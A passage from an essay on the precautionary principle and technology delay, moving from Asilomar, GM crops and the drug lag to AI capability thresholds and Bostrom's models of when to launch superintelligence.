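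About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed to replace the pause with a graded system in which experiments that appeared riskier needed stronger containment. Containment meant both secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. They judged a few experiments too dangerous to do at all. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, turned this system into guidelines with four levels of physical containment. Scientists who broke the guidelines risked losing their grants, but private companies did not have to follow them.

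The evidence that followed was mostly reassuring. In 1977, infectious disease specialists concluded that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* would be very hard to turn into an epidemic germ. NIH scientists then tested the worst case. They put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in mice into the bacteria and exposed mice to them. The bacteria almost never infected the mice. The NIH began to loosen its guidelines in 1978 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. Genentech, founded in 1976, engineered bacteria to make human insulin, which went on sale in 1982.

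Opponents of precaution can cite this history in their favor. The scientists stopped work over a hypothetical harm, which goes against Thierer's doctrine, and the harm never occurred. James Watson, who signed the letter, later regretted it. The scientists' alarm may also have spread to the public. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the research at Harvard and MIT for several months, and members of Congress introduced a series of bills to regulate it.

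A precaution that proves unnecessary wasn't necessarily a mistake. It should be judged by what people knew at the time and how much it held up the work. Only seven months passed between the letter and the conference, and the industry that grew out of the technique doesn't seem to have suffered much. The scientists also learned by experiment, as advocates of permissionless innovation recommend, but they worked inside containment until they knew more. Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist, built a general theory of safety on trial and error. Congress passed none of the bills before it, so nobody had to persuade a legislature to repeal anything when the evidence came in.

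Asilomar therefore went against the doctrine's recommendation to avoid constraints based on worst-case thinking, but followed its recommendation to favor flexible, bottom-up approaches. Both recommendations usually count against a statute. When people restrain themselves, someone applying the doctrine has to decide which recommendation matters more.

A company considering a pause today can't count on the conditions that made the Asilomar pause easy. In 1974 a small number of laboratories did the work, most of them relied on public grants, and few had commercial rivals. They all stopped together, so none fell behind. Anthropic's six-week delay in 2026 applied only to Anthropic. The scientists at Asilomar also had an interest in the decision, since most of them wanted to get back to work. Later evidence supported their judgment, but they could have been wrong.

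### Genetically modified crops

When the technique reached agriculture, the United States and Europe treated it differently. Under the Coordinated Framework of 1986, the White House left biotechnology to three existing agencies and the laws already in force, on the principle that regulators should judge the product and not the process that made it. This system was far from permissionless, since the Department of Agriculture controlled field trials and the Environmental Protection Agency had to register any plant that made its own insecticide. The Food and Drug Administration's safety consultation on new foods was formally voluntary, but developers routinely went through it.

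In Europe, a 1990 directive required developers to get authorisation if they used genetic engineering, even when a conventional breeder could sell a plant with the same trait without authorisation. From 1998 to 2004 the EU approved no new genetically modified crops, and a World Trade Organization panel later found the delay unjustified.

More than nine-tenths of the maize, soya and cotton that American farmers plant is genetically modified, while European farmers grow only one modified crop, a type of maize planted mostly in Spain. Europe does import a great deal of modified soya for animal feed. Nicholas Kalaitzandonakes and colleagues estimated in 2007 that regulatory compliance for one new type of modified maize cost a company about $6 million to $15 million. A large seed company can afford this far more easily than a university can.

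It is doubtful that Europe avoided any harm. In 2016 the American National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed the research and found no substantiated evidence that modified crops were riskier to eat than conventional ones. They did find that weeds had become a serious problem by evolving resistance to the herbicides sprayed on some of these crops. The benefits are easier to show on individual farms than across a country. Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined 147 studies in 2014 and found that modified crops had raised yields by 22 per cent and farmers' profits by 68 per cent, while cutting pesticide use by 37 per cent. However, the National Academies saw no sign that overall American yields had started growing faster.

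Supermarkets, as well as regulators, kept genetically modified crops out of Europe. In the late 1990s, soon after the mad cow disease scandal, they began dropping modified ingredients because customers didn't want them. Chander cites a researcher who told Congress in 2003 that modified organisms had gone from "wow" to "yuck" and that nanotechnology should avoid the same fate. Strict rules evidently don't guarantee public confidence, since Europe had both the stricter rules and the more hostile public.

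Critics of European precaution cite Golden Rice more often than any other case. In 2000, Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer announced that they had engineered rice to make beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. The World Health Organization has estimated that a lack of the vitamin blinds between 250,000 and 500,000 children a year, and that half of them die within a year of losing their sight. As many as 70 patents covered the techniques the inventors had used, but the owners of the important ones soon agreed to let poor farmers use the rice without paying.

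The public ones did not. The Philippines became the first country to approve the rice for commercial growing only in 2021, and a court there revoked the permit in 2024. Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman calculated in 2014 that the delay had led to the loss of at least 1.4 million years of healthy life in India alone. That figure depends on how soon a usable rice would have existed without the regulation. The first version contained too little beta-carotene, and a much richer one didn't appear until 2005. In 2014 the institute developing the rice reported that its leading version yielded less than the local varieties it was supposed to replace. Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover argue that these kinds of problems, rather than activists, explain most of the wait. Technical problems do explain some of the delay, but it is hard to attribute the 2024 court order to them, because the breeding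 was finished by then.

The restraint on Golden Rice was a legal mandate, and the people it was supposed to protect couldn't opt out. A seed company that decided against selling Golden Rice would have left others free to try. The harm from the delay is therefore much stronger evidence against legal precaution than against a developer's caution about its own product, unless that developer is the only one able to make it.

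### Which of these technologies AI resembles

When Thierer asked Congress for a moratorium on state AI laws, he cited as precedent the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped states from taxing online commerce in discriminatory ways. GovCIO Media & Research's *White House AI Framework Revives Early Internet Governance Debates* also traces the Trump administration's proposals for a single national AI policy to early internet policy.

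Dean Ball, who helped draft that administration's AI Action Plan, accepts half of the argument. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* (April 2026), he wrote that America had succeeded with computers, software and the internet because it regulated them lightly, and that it should still incline toward a light touch. "But AI really is different," he added, citing Mythos, a model that Anthropic had declined to release generally because of its skill at hacking. Anthropic said Mythos could knock out software that power plants and banks depend on. Some people doubted this, but Ball noted that Microsoft, Apple and JPMorgan Chase took it seriously enough to join Anthropic's effort to repair the flaws the model had found.

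Ball rejected a government takeover because foreigners make up as much as half of the research staff at leading AI companies, and a government project might not be able to employ them. He also rejected a licensing agency like the Food and Drug Administration because he thought the risks were too varied for one body to understand and the power too great to concentrate in it. He proposed transparency about the worst risks, government testing for threats to national security, and a network of private organisations, including METR, that would check whether companies' safeguards match their claims. A company's decision to hold back a product had moved him away from laissez-faire, and much of his proposal is meant to let outsiders check such decisions.

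Courts could deal one at a time with most of the harms that worried Congress in 1996, such as libel and indecency. An attack on a power grid is closer to what Berg feared, because it could spread before anyone understood it. In that respect, the biologists of 1974 are a better guide than the web companies of 1996, but their good outcome doesn't show that AI will turn out as well. Further testing made recombinant DNA look less dangerous, whereas a few more weeks of testing led OpenAI to believe that its Astra model had a capability the company previously couldn't rule out.

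Containment is also harder for AI. The biologists could use a weakened strain of *E. coli* that couldn't survive in the human gut, because it could still copy DNA, which was all they needed. A bank that wants Mythos to find vulnerabilities in its software needs the same skill that makes the model dangerous.

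## The case against the precautionary principle

Paul Berg put off his virus experiment without any evidence that the bacteria would hurt anyone. The precautionary principle is a family of rules that allow or require people to restrict an activity before anyone has proven that it causes harm. Its critics make two main arguments. Wildavsky, whose theory of trial and error inspired Thierer's book, argued that such precaution leaves people less safe. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who later ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, argued that the strong form of the principle gives no guidance on what to do.

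### Weak and strong versions

Governments adopted a weak version of the precautionary principle in the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under Principle 15, where there is a threat of "serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. This removes one excuse for inaction but doesn't require any particular action. If AI companies followed the same rule, a company that suspected its model could help poisoners couldn't refuse to install a cost-effective filter merely because nobody had proven the danger.

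The best-known strong version comes from a January 1998 meeting of 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and treaty negotiators at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. The Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) convened the meeting and published the text in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). The participants called for precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", even if science has not fully established cause and effect. They left out Rio's requirements that the damage be serious or irreversible and that the measures be cost-effective. They also put the burden of proof on the activity's proponents, who, the convenors explained, must "vouch for its harmlessness".

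Principle 15 is addressed to states, but the Wingspread participants listed corporations first, ahead of governments, among those who must take a precautionary approach. A company that writes itself a precautionary rule is therefore doing what they explicitly asked for, and an argument against their principle can't be dismissed as being only about government.

*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) also describes intermediate versions, using a classification from fellow legal scholar Richard Stewart. The mildest holds only that uncertainty about a substantial harm shouldn't rule out regulation. A stricter one keeps an activity some margin below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm. Under still stricter versions, a regulator may require the best available protective technology, or prohibit the activity altogether, unless its supporters can show that it poses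 no appreciable risk.

Sunstein accepts the weak versions of the precautionary principle. He calls them truisms, but useful against people who demand certainty before spending anything. In a 1998 survey, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until they were sure it was a problem. The version he attacks requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the regulation expensive. He counts a risk as possible only if it has some minimal scientific plausibility.

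Legislators have proposed something very close to this for AI, so it is not just a straw man. Reason's *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI* quotes a Hawaii bill that would have required regulation of any activity posing a substantial possible risk, "even if the supporting evidence is speculative". That phrase comes from Sunstein, who defined the precautionary principle this way in order to attack it. The bill would also have required AI developers to offer "affirmative proof of safety".

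### Sunstein's paralysis argument

Sunstein's complaint about the strong version is that it forbids every option, including doing nothing. He set the argument out in 2003 and developed it in his 2005 book. Its steps are:

1. The strong principle tells people to avoid any step that might endanger health, safety or the environment.
2. Restricting a technology is a step, and so is leaving it alone.
3. In nearly every case worth arguing about, each of these steps might endanger someone.
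4. So the principle forbids all of them.
5. A rule that forbids every option gives no guidance.

Line 3 needs the most defense. A ban on nuclear power avoids the risk of a meltdown, but utilities may then burn more coal, which pollutes the air and warms the climate. A ban on asbestos leads manufacturers to use substitutes, some of which also cause cancer. Ground-level ozone harms people who breathe it, though there is some evidence that it also protects them from skin cancer and cataracts. Under the precautionary principle, the same uncertainty about cause and effect would require both regulating ozone strictly and not regulating it at all.

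The limit on arsenic in American drinking water shows how a restriction can backfire. The limit was 50 parts per billion, and the Clinton administration wanted to lower it to 10. According to Sunstein, this would cost over $200 million a year and might save between five and 112 lives a year. But the head of the Environmental Protection Agency warned that the cost had already forced some small water companies to close. Their customers then dug private wells in regions where natural arsenic could reach 700 parts per billion.

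Sunstein argues that so many people find the principle helpful because they look at only some of the risks. They feel a loss more keenly than a forgone gain, trust nature too much, and worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. A terrorist with a chatbot is much easier to picture than a patient who goes without a medicine that nobody has invented. Still, these biases don't show that a particular fear is mistaken, and inside a company they may discourage caution, because the loss that comes most easily to mind there is the revenue from a delayed product.

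A defender of the strong version can try to reject line 1. The Wingspread participants wanted decision-makers to examine "the full range of alternatives, including no action", so anyone who followed their whole statement would have to look at the coal as well as the reactor. But they didn't explain how to choose when every alternative carries some risk. Critics can therefore still object that the principle gives no guidance, though now because it is incomplete rather than because it contradicts itself.

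The defender might instead say that the principle applies only to new activities, and not to restrictions on them. That makes it consistent, but the defender then has to explain why a death caused by banning a medicine should count for less than a death caused by approving one. One possible reason is that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, but this gives a regulator little help, since a ban stops people from obtaining something that might save them. Sunstein never mentions government in his argument, so it also applies to a company that adopts the strong principle, but the company can make better use of this distinction. A developer whose model helps someone poison a city has contributed to the deaths, whereas one that never released the model has at most failed to do some good.

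### Wildavsky and the value of error

Part of the nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted down on 28 March 1979. Four days later, Wildavsky (1979), in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to the magazine American Scientist, argued that the accident didn't change his view of risk. He had recently published an article called "No Risk Is the Highest Risk of All", and readers might have thought this an awkward moment for it. His replies there and in his 1988 book amount to this argument:

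1. People learn how to make a technology safe by making errors with it and correcting them.
2. Nobody can guarantee in advance that a new trial will be free of error.
3. So a rule that allows no trial without such a guarantee prevents new trials.
4. Without new trials, people stop learning, and they go on suffering from old hazards that new technologies could have reduced.
5. So the rule makes people less safe.

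One critic of the precautionary principle thought that the steam engine would have failed a test requiring developers to prove a technology safe before using it. The objection to this burden of proof has force because there is always another hypothetical harm for a developer to rule out. The harm from existing hazards is easy to overlook because they are familiar. A dangerous coal mine, for example, can keep operating without new permission.

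Wildavsky distinguished anticipation, which means predicting a harm and preventing it, from resilience, which means being able to recover from harm, including harm that nobody predicted. A town beside a river can build a wall high enough for the worst flood it expects, or it can put the money into savings, boats and a good hospital. The wall works better if the forecast is right, but the savings and the hospital would also help after a fire.

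Wildavsky and Wildavsky argue in the encyclopedia article *Risk and Safety* that anticipation succeeds only when people know what will happen, how likely it is and how to prevent it without making matters worse. People often lack this knowledge. Resilience needs much less foresight but a large stock of general resources, such as wealth, knowledge and capable organisations. Spending those resources on preventing imagined harms leaves less for dealing with the harms that occur. The article quotes Peter Huber's estimate that, for a 45-year-old factory worker, a 15 per cent rise in income reduces risk about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. However, some of the link between income and safety probably exists because healthier people tend to earn more.

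Wildavsky still wanted some anticipation. He wrote in the letter that the choice was how to balance anticipation and resilience, and that people should guard against "only the most likely or most dangerous" evils. His summary in *Searching for Safety* likewise grants that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. He also said he would want to limit nuclear power if it seemed likely to dominate the energy industry, because a society that relies on one source has no alternative if that source fails. The same reasoning would count against letting most of a country's banks and hospitals depend on two or three AI models.

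### When the error can't be survived

In Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a review of the book, Walter Olson describes a free society as one in which a great many people make "small forays into the world". Some come to harm, and the rest learn from them. The argument depends on the forays being small. Wildavsky's first line is true only of errors that leave somebody alive and able to correct them. He remarked that a second generation can't learn from a first generation that doesn't exist. He meant that somebody has to start, but the remark is equally true if the first generation doesn't survive.

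A risk of ruin, meaning a loss from which there is no recovery, can seem worth taking once but be very unwise to take repeatedly. If each trial carries an independent 1 per cent chance of ruin, the chance of surviving two trials is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98 per cent. It falls below half at the 69th trial, and by the 100th it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

A clean record also offers little reassurance. Someone who began by thinking that the risk of ruin per trial was equally likely to be 1 per cent or zero would still have to give the 1 per cent risk a probability of about 27 per cent after 100 trials without ruin. If ruin is the only possible error, the survivors have never seen an error and have learned very little from their trials.

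A follower of Wildavsky can reasonably reply that real technologies usually produce smaller accidents first, and people learn from these how to avoid larger ones. If the first trial carries a 1 per cent risk and the lessons from each trial halve the risk in the next, the chance of surviving an endless series of trials is about 98 per cent. The breach at Hugging Face was a useful error of this kind, since OpenAI restructured its research systems afterwards. But the lessons of small errors carry over only if the large ones have similar causes. Learning to confine AI agents better in training doesn't show anyone how to stop a novice from making a pathogen.

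The other reply is that the trials may not be independent. The 1 per cent may express doubt about whether a technology is dangerous at all. Suppose there is a 99 per cent chance that it can never cause ruin, and a 1 per cent chance that the first use will. Surviving the first trial would then show that the technology is safe, and the chance of surviving 100 trials would still be 99 per cent. Frontier models probably fall between this case and full independence. Opening a chatbot that has been in use for two years is no new cause for worry, but each new generation of models has abilities that the previous one lacked, so past survival is only partial evidence of safety.

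### Precaution for catastrophes only

Nassim Taleb, Rupert Read and colleagues argue in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014) that ordinary cost-benefit analysis fails when one possible outcome is ruin, because no later benefits can make up for it and repeated exposure brings it closer to certainty. They base their own version of the principle on this argument, but would apply it only where harm could spread through a whole system and be irreversible. There, they want near-certainty of safety before anyone goes ahead. They think this narrow scope avoids paralysis, since a person who crosses the road risks her own life and not the survival of humanity.

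Taleb and his colleagues classed nuclear energy as a mostly local danger that ordinary risk management could handle, but wanted severe limits on genetically modified crops, whose genes could spread. The National Academies' reassuring review of the crops two years later makes this application of the principle uncomfortable. They can answer that people exposed to a small risk of ruin usually see no harm until the ruin comes. The answer is correct, but they could give it equally well after another century of harmless harvests, and a rule for deciding when to stop worrying has to let some amount of evidence count.

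More generally, anyone can allege that anything carries a tiny probability of ruin. A new crop might upset an ecosystem and cause a global famine. Banning the crop might also cause a famine, and the famine a nuclear war. If an allegation is enough to rule out an action, the precautionary principle rules out both growing the crop and banning it. This is the paralysis Sunstein described, with larger alleged harms. Asking whether the harm could spread and become irreversible excludes many cases, but a determined alarmist can usually describe a chain of events that passes both tests. These tests lack a standard of evidence for taking such a chain seriously.

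The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tries to defend a narrow version of the precautionary principle in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He starts from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Following John Rawls, he thinks the rule is reasonable when people have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond the minimum that maximin secures, and the alternatives could have unacceptable outcomes. He adds that the outcomes must be realistic, which rules out far-fetched scenarios such as a famine that leads to nuclear war. But people will disagree about what is realistic, especially for technologies with no track record.

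The condition about gains is the hardest for AI to meet. If a model might help cure diseases, few people could honestly say they care little about what they would lose by never releasing it. They could more easily say this about delaying its release by four weeks to improve its safeguards. Gardiner's conditions therefore give much stronger support to a threshold that calls for safeguards than to one that calls for an indefinite halt. Recommending precautions that sacrifice little is still useful, because companies and governments have refused such precautions on the ground that nobody had proven the danger. The Rio signatories thought the recommendation worth writing down for that reason.

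*Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle*, a chapter of Sunstein's *Laws of Fear* (2005), proposes an Anti-Catastrophe Principle for catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. Sunstein says regulators facing such risks might well do best to identify the worst-case scenarios and eliminate the worst of them. The publisher's description of the book calls this a narrow principle, to be used alongside close attention to costs and benefits. It escapes his own objection to the precautionary principle because it compares the worst outcomes instead of treating every possible risk as a reason to stop. For example, the worst outcome from coal smoke may be less bad than a runaway epidemic.

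Maximin has a well-known defect, which is that it ignores everything except the worst case. It would recommend the same choice whether a technology promised to save ten lives or ten million. It also gives no answer if the worst outcomes of acting and of waiting are equally terrible, as they might be if an AI model could either cause a pandemic or stop one. And because it makes no use of probabilities, it is badly exposed to alarmists. Sunstein's restriction to cases where probabilities are unavailable does limit the damage: once people can make a decent estimate, they should go back to weighing costs and benefits. (Thierer's exception for catastrophic harm goes the other way, since he also asks for high probability.)

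### Are capability thresholds precautionary?

A developer that followed the strong version of the principle could hardly release anything, because any general-purpose model might help somebody do something terrible and no test can prove that it won't. A developer that uses capability thresholds may release a model that reaches none of them, even though nobody has proven it harmless. A measured ability triggers the stronger safeguards, and the mere possibility of harm is usually not enough.

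Even when a model crosses a threshold, the usual response is to require safeguards. This resembles the version of the precautionary principle in Stewart's classification that requires the best available technology, and it is some distance from prohibition. It also resembles Sunstein's recommendation for making the weak version work, which is to match the response to the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify more research, stronger evidence disclosure, and still stronger evidence controls. The successive levels in OpenAI's framework do roughly this for evidence of a model's abilities.

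But inferring harm from a model's abilities requires a prediction. A test can show that a model answers a virologist's questions correctly, but not how many people would misuse the answers or whether a novice who had them would succeed in a laboratory. Wildavsky observed that people can anticipate a risk only from experience or theory, and if experience is too dangerous, "only theory is left." The threat model behind a threshold is such a theory, so his doubts about anticipation apply to it whether the company or a legislature wrote it.

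These objections apply with more force when a company acts before it knows that a model has reached the threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model needed them, and OpenAI reasoned in the same way about Astra. Both companies put the burden of proof where the Wingspread participants wanted it. This did little harm in Astra's case, since the release followed within weeks. But the "cannot rule out" standard gets easier to meet as models improve. A company can rule out the danger when a weak model fails a capability test, but this becomes very hard once models pass most of the tests that a laboratory can safely run. A company that activates its safeguards on this basis may end up activating them for every model. It would then bear the expense of trying to prove a negative, which Wildavsky warned about.

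Vague thresholds also allow speculation. For example, Anthropic declared its threshold for automated research met partly because of its expectations. Such a threshold can catch a danger early, but whether it is met can depend on the mood of whoever is judging.

Anthropic's recommendation that the whole industry show that even a state-backed team couldn't cause a catastrophe with its models is probably the closest these documents come to the strong version of the precautionary principle. It is nearly a demand for proof of safety. Anthropic hasn't promised to meet it alone, and getting everyone to meet it would probably take a law. The critique of strong precaution therefore applies most strongly to this recommendation, and much less to what Anthropic has promised to do by itself.

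Wildavsky's main objection to precaution, that it ends trials, does not apply to most self-imposed frameworks. Testing a model in confinement is itself a series of trials, with errors that people can survive. And when one company waits, others can keep experimenting. His argument for varied responses to risk is more troubling. He warned that a uniform response "is likely to be as wrong as it is late", and the frontier developers' frameworks are already very similar. If they all test for the same few dangers, they may all miss the same one. A law that fixed the list of tests would make this worse, because no company could drop a useless test without waiting for a regulator.

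Sunstein's charge of paralysis also fails against safety frameworks, since they don't forbid every option. His complaint about looking at only some of the risks does apply. Anthropic at least weighs benefits against the remaining risk in its Risk Reports, but the frameworks' thresholds all concern what might go wrong if a model is developed or released. No company has named in advance a level of usefulness at which withholding a model would call for the same kind of review.

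## What delay costs, and how to weigh it against risk

When a company holds back a useful product, some people go without its benefits, and a few may die as a result. Whether the delay was worth it depends on how much harm it prevented. John Graham and Jonathan Wiener provided terms for this comparison in *Risk versus Risk* (1995), a book of American case studies in health and environmental policy. The target risk is the danger people are trying to reduce, and a countervailing risk is any danger they create or prolong by doing so. A situation involving both is a risk-risk tradeoff.

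It matters who bears each risk. Someone who takes aspirin for a headache and gets a bleeding stomach has at least chosen the risk himself. A company that withholds a model for fear that it could help cause an epidemic may leave different people worse off, such as patients waiting for a drug, without asking them. Graham and Wiener also urged decision-makers to look for "risk-superior" measures, which reduce both risks at once.

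### The drug lag

Economists have studied the harm from delay most closely in drug approval. Thalidomide, a sedative sold widely in Europe around 1960, caused severe birth defects in some 10,000 children. Congress responded in 1962 by requiring manufacturers to prove to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug worked. Before then, they only had to show that it was safe.

The economist Sam Peltzman published an evaluation of the law in 1973. Companies had introduced about 40 chemically new drugs a year in the decade before the law and about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman estimated from earlier trends how many would have appeared without the law, and blamed it for almost all the fall. He then looked for a compensating gain. If the old market had been full of useless drugs, doctors should have tried and abandoned many of them, and the drugs approved under the new law should have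 held their sales better. He found little difference. He put the net loss to patients at the equivalent of a 5 to 10 per cent tax on their medicines.

William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, compared when new drugs became available in the United States and Britain, and called the American delay the "drug lag". His best-known example was the beta-blockers, which slow the heart and lower blood pressure. Americans got the first widely used one about three years after the British did, and waited even longer for the FDA to approve it for angina and high blood pressure. In 1981 the agency approved another, timolol, for people who had survived a heart attack, and estimated that it could save 7,000 to 10,000 lives a year. Critics multiplied that figure by the years of waiting and got a death toll in the tens of thousands.

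A drug regulator can err by approving a bad drug or by holding back a good one. The parents of a child harmed by thalidomide knew what had happened and whom to blame, but the widow of a man who died of his second heart attack in 1979 didn't know that a drug might have saved him. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the mid-1970s, complained that he couldn't find a single case in which Congress had investigated his agency for failing to approve a drug. Officials who are blamed only for approving bad drugs will hold back more good ones.

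Later work suggests the loss was real but makes its size much less certain. Henry Grabowski and colleagues found in 1978 that new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States over the 1960s, but also fell about threefold in Britain, which had no such law, so something other than the law must explain much of the decline. Peltzman's claim that few useless drugs had been on sale also looks doubtful, because when the FDA had some 3,400 older products reviewed, it judged about 1,000 ineffective. David Dranove and David Meltzer found in 1994 that more important drugs tended to reach patients sooner, so a count of delayed drugs exaggerates the harm.

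The beta-blocker figure also has problems. The large Norwegian trial that showed timolol's benefit after a heart attack was published in April 1981, only seven months before the FDA approved that use, so doctors in the 1970s would have prescribed it for this purpose on much weaker evidence. Practolol, a beta-blocker that Wardell thought could save 10,000 American lives a year, damaged some patients' eyes and abdomens, and its maker took it off the British market in the mid-1970s.

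Still, faster approval seems to have done more good than harm. The FDA began reviewing drugs more quickly in the 1990s, and Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that this had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from drugs that later proved unsafe at 56,000 years at most. But Daniel Carpenter and colleagues (2008) found that drugs approved just before the agency's new deadlines were more likely to have serious safety problems later, which suggests that deadlines can rush reviewers too much.

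The sums apply to a company's delay as much as to an agency's. A patient who goes without is no better off because the decision was voluntary. But Schmidt's explanation of why officials delay too much mostly fails for companies, which lose sales when they wait and so are likelier to release too early. (They will still undercount the benefits of release, since a cured patient usually gains far more than the price of the cure.)

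### A rule for comparing delay with risk

Suppose a delay lasts T months and forgoes benefits worth B in each of them. It lowers the probability of a harm of size H from p to q. The delay pays if

(p − q) × H > B × T

The left side is the expected harm avoided by waiting, and the right side is the price of waiting.

The numbers in this example are invented. A new AI model would save 100 lives a month by helping doctors, but it might also help somebody start an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. If the company releases it now, the probability of the epidemic is 2 per cent. Two months of work on the safeguards would lower that to 1 per cent. Waiting would avoid 0.01 × 100,000 = 1,000 expected deaths, but the model would save 2 × 100 = 200 fewer lives. The company should therefore wait, though different numbers could easily change that answer.

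| Change to the example | Expected deaths avoided by waiting | Lives lost by waiting | Does the delay pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 200 | Yes |
| The model would save 600 lives a month | 1,000 | 1,200 | No |
| The epidemic would kill 10,000 people | 100 | 200 | No |
| The work lowers the risk only to 1.9 per cent | 100 | 200 | No |
| The same work takes a year | 1,000 | 1,200 | No |

The rule depends on p − q, the amount of danger a delay would remove, though people who argue about AI mostly argue about p, the size of the danger. If a model carried a 50 per cent risk of disaster that no amount of waiting could reduce, that would be an excellent reason never to release it, but it wouldn't justify delaying the release from April to June.

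A delay can also pass the test and still be much too long. Suppose that every two months of further work halves the remaining risk, but each two months of delay loses 200 lives. The first two months avoid 1,000 expected deaths, the next two 500, the next two 250 and the next two 125. The company should therefore end the delay after six months, when it has saved 1,750 lives and lost 600. Eighteen months would save 1,996 lives and lose 1,800, which is only slightly better than no delay and far worse than six months. A fair test compares a pause with shorter pauses as well as with none.

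Irreversibility affects the calculation in two ways. It makes H larger, because a harm that nobody can repair deprives people of all the later benefits they would otherwise have had. It also makes the two choices unequal, because a company that waits can still release its model next month, but one that has published a model's weights can't get them back. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when one option can't be undone and better information is coming, a calculation that ignores that information favours the irreversible option too much. This doesn't always strengthen the case for waiting, because deaths during a delay are irreversible too.

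Information can be worth waiting for even if the wait makes the product no safer. Suppose the 2 per cent is the chance that the model has a flaw certain to cause the epidemic, and that a one-month test would reveal it. Releasing the model now would lose an expected 0.02 × 100,000 = 2,000 lives. Testing would lose 100 lives, plus another 1,000 if the model fails and needs perhaps ten months of repairs, for an expected loss of 100 + 0.02 × 1,000 = 120 lives. The test helps only if the company would repair a flawed model before releasing it. If it would release the model whatever the result, the month's delay loses 100 lives without reducing the risk.

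The United States escaped most of the thalidomide disaster by delaying the drug's approval. The American company that wanted to sell it applied in September 1960, and Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept asking for more data. She had no evidence that the drug harmed unborn children, but by the end of 1961 German doctors had found such evidence and the maker had withdrawn the drug in Germany. The delay helped because other countries had used the drug first and learned of the danger through terrible harm to their own people. If every country had waited, the evidence would probably have come much later, if anyone had thought to look for it at all.

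### Formal models of when to launch

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied similar reasoning to technology as a whole in a 2003 paper, "Astronomical Waste". He assumed that humanity's descendants could one day settle nearby galaxies, and calculated that every second of delay forgoes the potential for at least 10¹⁴ human lives. He nevertheless concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed. The galaxies will last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years uses up only about 1 per cent of a billion-year future. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of that length. This result depends on giving people who might never exist the same weight as people alive today.

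Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, repeats the calculation but counts only people alive now. Superintelligence here means AI that could, among much else, cure all diseases and reverse ageing. Bostrom assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without it and 1,400 with it, the average if everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that launching it kills everybody at once, launching raises life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x is below about 97 per cent. He compares launching it to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

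The 97 per cent owes nearly everything to the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the same formula would put the limit at 33 per cent. And the formula compares launching now with never launching, which is seldom the choice. When Bostrom lets safety work reduce the risk over time, the best delay in years becomes

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the initial risk, m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400), and r measures how fast safety work reduces the risk. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. Roughly, waiting is worthwhile as long as another year's safety work cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than the chance of dying of something else that year, which he sets at 2.5 per cent.

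With a starting risk of 20 per cent, the formula gives no delay if safety work removes 1 per cent of the remaining risk each year, about eight months if it removes 10 per cent, 2.6 years at 50 per cent, and 1.3 years at 90 per cent. The delay is longest at intermediate rates because waiting is pointless if safety work achieves nothing, and a short wait is enough if it goes very well. The delay also gets longer as the starting risk rises. With a starting risk of 50 per cent, and 10 per cent of the remaining risk removed each year, the best delay is about nine years.

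Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety work progresses steadily. He expects it to go fastest just after a dangerous system first exists, when researchers can study the system itself, and to slow down once they have solved the easier problems. On those assumptions, it is usually best to hurry until the capability arrives and then pause for some months or a few years before using it widely. He also considers imperfect tests, which can tell a terrible system from a passable one but can hardly distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. Even these improve the outcome, provided those in charge let the results change their decision. A capability threshold followed by tests and safeguards is a similar approach.

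In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent. That is a little unfair, because a pause is so often optimal in Bostrom's models. But the paper's conclusions depend largely on whom it counts, and Bostrom warns in the version he posted on a discussion forum that it leaves out important factors, including any analysis aimed at minimising existential risk. Nothing in the 2026 paper refutes his 2003 one. Readers who give much weight to future generations have reason to take the 2003 result more seriously, while someone with a fatal illness has good reason to prefer the 2026 result.

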